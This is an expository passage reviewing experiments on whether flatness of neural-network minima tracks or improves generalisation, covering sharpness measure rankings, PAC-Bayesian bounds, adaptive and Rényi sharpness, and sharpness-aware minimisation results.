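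## Experiments: does flatness track or improve test error?

Two kinds of experiment test whether flatter networks perform better on new data. In a correlational study, researchers train many networks, measure the flatness of each, and check whether the flatter ones have smaller generalisation gaps. In an intervention, they change the training method to favour flat regions and check whether test error falls. Neither kind needs a non-vacuous bound, so researchers can run both on networks for which every bound based on noisy weights is vacuous.

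Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that networks trained with large batches reached sharper minima and did worse on new data. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) call this work seminal in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Sharp minima may generalise badly, or large batches may independently cause both the sharpness and the poor performance. An experiment that varies only the batch size cannot distinguish between these explanations.

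### Ranking thousands of networks

Yiding Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) by varying seven hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout, depth, width and optimiser. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second data set, photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Training stopped when a network's log loss on the training data reached 0.01. Without a common stopping point, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss would have predicted the generalisation gap.

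To score a measure, they used Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the same order as the generalisation gap, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the right order. But a measure that depended only on a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would still score 0.36. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups and over the seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average, which they call Ψ.

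The loss of accuracy under noise depends on the noise level, so the experiments fixed the training error and solved for σ. A binary search starts with a lower and an upper limit for σ. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise to the parameters several times, with σ set to the midpoint, and measures the training accuracy. If accuracy falls by more than the target of ten percentage points, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. Otherwise it becomes the new lower limit. The search ends close to the largest σ that keeps the training error at about 10%. Sharpness is measured as 1/σ², so a network that tolerates twice the σ has a quarter of the sharpness.

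The same σ gives a PAC-Bayesian measure. If the prior and posterior both have width σ, the KL reduces to its distance term, ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). The noisy training error is about the same for every network, so the bounds differ only through this term. The search covers fewer than 20,000 values of σ, and accounting for the choice among them adds about 10 nats.

Jiang and colleagues also used gradient ascent to search for the most harmful perturbation. One version limits the change in every weight to the same size α, and another limits it to a fraction α′ of the weight's size. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 scores. To compute the path norm, a norm-based measure, they square every weight, then sum the network's outputs for an input of all ones.

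| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perturbation relative to weight size, 1/α′² | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Worst perturbation, 1/α² | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian noise, 1/σ² | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| PAC-Bayesian, prior centred at zero | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PAC-Bayesian, prior centred at the initial weights | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |

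Apart from the path norm, the norm-based measures in this table predicted the generalisation gap poorly. Networks with a lower spectral-norm bound tended to have larger gaps, mainly because deeper networks had higher bounds but generalised better.

The two PAC-Bayesian rows are harder to reconcile with the theory. Dziugaite and Roy got non-vacuous bounds by centring the prior at the initial weights, but here that choice made the measure almost useless for ranking networks. Networks that moved further from their initial weights tended to have smaller gaps, so multiplying 1/σ² by the squared distance cancelled most of its predictive power. These scores therefore support noise tolerance as a predictor much more than the KL. The worst-case measures also ranked networks better than the average-case ones, although the worst-case bounds are looser.

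The ranking of the measures depended on the loss at which training stopped. When training stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the path norm had a Ψ of 0.35, and the best flatness measure had 0.26.

Varying seven hyperparameters did not remove the confounding either. Jiang and colleagues also tested simple rules such as "a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap." For networks that differed only in learning rate, this rule scored 0.73 and the flatness measure 1/α′² scored 0.76. For weight decay both the rule and the measure scored 0.74, and for batch size the rule scored 0.65 and the measure 0.57. This comparison is harder on the flatness measure, because one formula had to work for every hyperparameter. Still, someone who knew the training settings would have learned little more about the gap from the measure.

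A further test was how much a measure reduces the uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of their hyperparameters are already known. In the least favourable case, 1/α′² removed about 5% of that uncertainty.

### Averages that hide failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the methods of Jiang and colleagues can obscure both the failures and the successes of a measure. It proposes judging measures by *distributional robustness*, which requires a measure to predict well in every one of a family of settings.

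In the 2019 scores, the PAC-Bayesian bound for worst-case perturbations, with the prior centred at zero, had a Ψ of 0.40 but scored −0.36 for networks that differed only in dropout. More dropout made the bound larger while the generalisation gap shrank. The score of 1/σ² for dropout was about zero. Of the flatness measures in the table, only 1/α′² had a positive score for all seven hyperparameters, and its lowest was 0.15. Each hyperparameter's score is an average over as many as 729 groups of networks, so the measures may do worse in some groups.

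### Larger and pretrained networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested flatness on the kinds of network that had become standard by 2023. They used *adaptive sharpness*, the largest rise in training loss when each weight may change by up to a fraction ρ of its own size. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network also rescales the permitted changes, so it leaves this measure the same. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They looked for a correlation with test error and, failing that, for a weaker pattern in which the flattest networks at least do well. (The theorem in *Flatness and Generalization* is of this weaker kind.)

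| Networks | Number | Adaptive sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Correlation near zero or negative |
| CLIP, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful correlation on ImageNet, negative on shifted data |
| BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | 50 | Correlation of at most 0.04 |
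| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | Strong only among networks with the same data augmentation |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | As low as −0.68 |

The experiments supported neither pattern. The BERT comparison is the cleanest because those networks differed only in their random seeds, so differences in hyperparameters could not create or mask a correlation. Their errors on ordinary test data were almost the same, which left little variation for sharpness to predict. On one harder set of sentences, the errors ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness did not predict those either.

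Higher learning rates led to flatter minima. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch. For CLIP, a high rate destroys features the model learned from a much larger data set, so the flatter networks did worse on sketches and other unusual images. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that when a high learning rate does help, the benefit is closely tied to the amount of random noise in SGD. Batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay control the same noise. A study that varies all of these therefore largely measures the same trend several times, so the 2019 results from varying seven hyperparameters are weaker evidence than they seem.

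These results count against the general claim that flatter minima generalise better, but they do not contradict the PAC-Bayesian theorems, which do not cover test data from a different distribution. The perturbations were also tiny, since the main ImageNet results used ρ = 0.002, which changes any weight by at most 0.2%. If a posterior had Gaussian noise of that relative size and the prior's width matched the size of each weight, each weight would add about 6 nats to the KL. With 1.28 million training images, McAllester's bound would then be vacuous for any network with more than about 400,000 weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues do, however, report similar results at other radii.

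They also give a simple case in which the right measure depends on the data. Take a linear predictor whose coefficients β are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both equal 1. For (½, ½, ½, ½), average-case sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is ½, so the first predictor is flatter by the average-case measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter equally. In an experiment with 200 such predictors and a target with few non-zero coefficients, average-case sharpness had a correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss.

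A newer bound with flatness terms, from Lemire Paquin and colleagues, has a similar problem. They computed it for networks with one hidden layer of varying width. The bound was vacuous at the real sample size, so they evaluated it as if there were 10¹¹ examples to see the trend. Each doubling of the width raised the bound by 21% to 30%, depending on the learning rate, while the test error fell by 3% to 7%.

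### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, suggest that earlier measures failed because they used the wrong summary of the Hessian. Their measure ignores the overall size of the curvatures and uses only how evenly they are spread. Divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by their sum, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to one like probabilities. The *Rényi entropy* of order α is

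H_α = (1/(1 − α)) · ln Σ pᵢ^α,

and Rényi sharpness is −H_α. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, H_α is ln k for every α. Scaling a whole layer of a ReLU network up or down multiplies all of that layer's eigenvalues by the same factor, so it does not affect the measure.

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNets and vision transformers on three image data sets and found that Rényi sharpness had a stronger rank correlation with the generalisation gap than the alternatives, which included the trace of the Hessian, a PAC-Bayesian measure and adaptive sharpness. But they reported results for the order α that gave the highest correlation in each case, which they could identify only after measuring the gaps. They also searched over 13 radii for two of the rival measures. They recommend α = 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the shape of the spectrum. This rule matched the best α in 1,451 of 1,630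 cases, but it came from the same kind of experiment. They varied the learning rate, the optimiser and the weight decay, so the objection about noise in SGD applies here too.

Even a reliable correlation would not support the argument for wide posteriors, because Rényi sharpness can rank networks in the opposite order to the PAC-Bayesian calculation. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 directions whose curvatures add up to 20, with s = 1 and λ = 5,000 as in the earlier calculation. If 20 directions have curvature 1 and the others are flat, the KL from the posterior's width plus λ times the rise in loss comes to 85 nats. If all 1,000 have curvature 0.02, the total is about 2,300 nats. The PAC-Bayesian calculation therefore strongly favours the uneven spectrum, although the even one is flatter by Rényi sharpness.

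Zhang and colleagues present two PAC-Bayesian bounds that contain H_α, but it barely affects either. For a layer with a million weights, H_α lies between 0 and 13.8. One bound contains it only through the factor exp(−H_α/1,000,000), which is very close to 1. In the other, it can change the complexity term by at most about 7 nats, which is negligible with 50,000 examples.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

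An intervention avoids some of this confounding, because the experimenter decides which networks get the flatness-seeking method. The most widely used such method is *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples, and move uphill from the current weights w to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to w, and use this second gradient for an ordinary descent step.

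The uphill move raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖, so SAM roughly minimises the training loss plus ρ times the length of the gradient. Each update takes two gradient computations instead of one.

The PAC-Bayesian bound that motivated SAM starts from the average loss under noise, which is very different from the worst nearby loss. A random perturbation is as likely to point downhill as uphill, so the gradient's effect cancels on average and only the effect of curvature remains. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive formulas for both the average-case and worst-case versions of adaptive sharpness. At small radii, the average-case version depends on the trace of a rescaled Hessian, while the worst-case version depends on the gradient or, at a minimum of the loss, on the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian. With a radius of ρ = 0.05 and a gradient of length 1, SAM's uphill step raises the loss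 by about 0.05. In a network with 11 million weights, roughly the size of a ResNet-18, random noise of the same length typically changes the loss by only about 0.000015 through the gradient.

The bound is also vacuous at the radii used in practice. If Gaussian noise has typical length ρ and training moved the weights by a distance D, the best prior width gives a KL of (d/2) ln(1 + D²/ρ²). With 11 million weights, D = 1 and ρ = 0.05, this is 33 million nats, about 330 times the limit of 2n = 100,000 for 50,000 examples. A non-vacuous bound would need a radius more than seven times as large as D. The bound therefore cannot explain why SAM works, though it may have motivated the method.

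SAM improves accuracy. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary SGD, an adaptive version (ASAM) that scales the perturbation to each weight, and their own variant, RSAM. The table gives the mean test accuracy over five runs.

| Data set and network | SGD | SAM | ASAM | RSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
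| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 72.6% | 74.9% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 60.7% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned vision transformer | 88.3% | 89.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

On CIFAR-100, SAM's gain over SGD is one to two percentage points, much larger than the standard errors. All methods trained for the same number of passes through the data, so SGD used about half as much computation as SAM. A comparison with equal computation might show a smaller gain.

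### Does flatness cause the gains?

SAM's accuracy figures alone do not show that it works by finding flat minima, and several findings suggest that it also does something else. In Wen and colleagues' artificial problems, SAM avoided bad minima that were as flat as the good ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAM particularly helped vision transformers, but they found that sharpness predicted test error least well for that architecture. They also cite a 2022 analysis by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, which stresses that sharpness should be computed on a small subset of the training examples.

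Batches matter because SAM penalises the length of the gradient on each batch. This gradient is usually nonzero even at a minimum, where the gradient over the whole training set is zero. The penalty therefore favours weights at which different batches have similar gradients. The PAC-Bayesian bound uses the average loss over the whole training set under Gaussian noise, which does not measure this similarity.

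RSAM is no easier to interpret. It is meant to penalise Rényi sharpness, but Zhang and colleagues replace the Hessian with the squared entries of the gradient to save computation. The update then takes its second gradient at a point along the gradient g, as SAM does. That point is uphill when α is above 1, so only the distance differs from SAM's, and downhill when α is below 1. RSAM's small advantage over SAM could therefore come from a better step length, so it is weak evidence that the evenness of the Hessian's spectrum matters.

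### Penalising the flatness terms of a bound

A more direct test is to penalise the quantities that appear in a theorem. Lemire Paquin and colleagues turned the first and second derivatives in their Jensen-gap bound into a training penalty. They estimated this penalty, which does not use the labels, with a few random vectors on 50 images at a time.

An eight-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy as the batch size grew from 256 to 4,096 images, and the loss was faster without the penalty. At a batch size of 4,096 and 160 passes through the data, the penalty raised test accuracy from 78.8% to 81.5%. Estimating the penalty on 1,024 images instead of 50 raised accuracy to 81.7%. The gains were larger when 20% of the training labels were wrong.

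Whether the penalty helped depended on the choice of coordinates. The version computed on the raw weights barely improved on the baseline, possibly because the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard size. Multiplying the preceding weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the derivatives with respect to those weights ten times smaller, so training can reduce the penalty without making the function more robust. The penalty helped when Lemire Paquin and colleagues merged the normalisation into the weights before taking derivatives, or when they divided each layer's weights by their overall length.

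This is better evidence for flatness than SAM's gains are, because the penalty comes from the bound and works only in coordinates that respect the network's symmetries. But the penalty also limits how strongly the scores respond to every weight, which could reduce overfitting in other ways. The baseline had no penalty in its place, so the experiment doesn't show that flatness works better than another form of regularisation with the same amount of tuning. The networks were also far less accurate than the WideResNets that reached 97% on the same data set.

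The bound also suggests penalising the size of the weights, but this did not help further in preliminary experiments. This negative result is hard to interpret because, as Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2019, a penalty can fail either because it makes the loss harder to minimise or because the optimiser already keeps the penalised quantity low. Lemire Paquin and colleagues suspect that the penalty did not help because batch normalisation already gives some control over scale.
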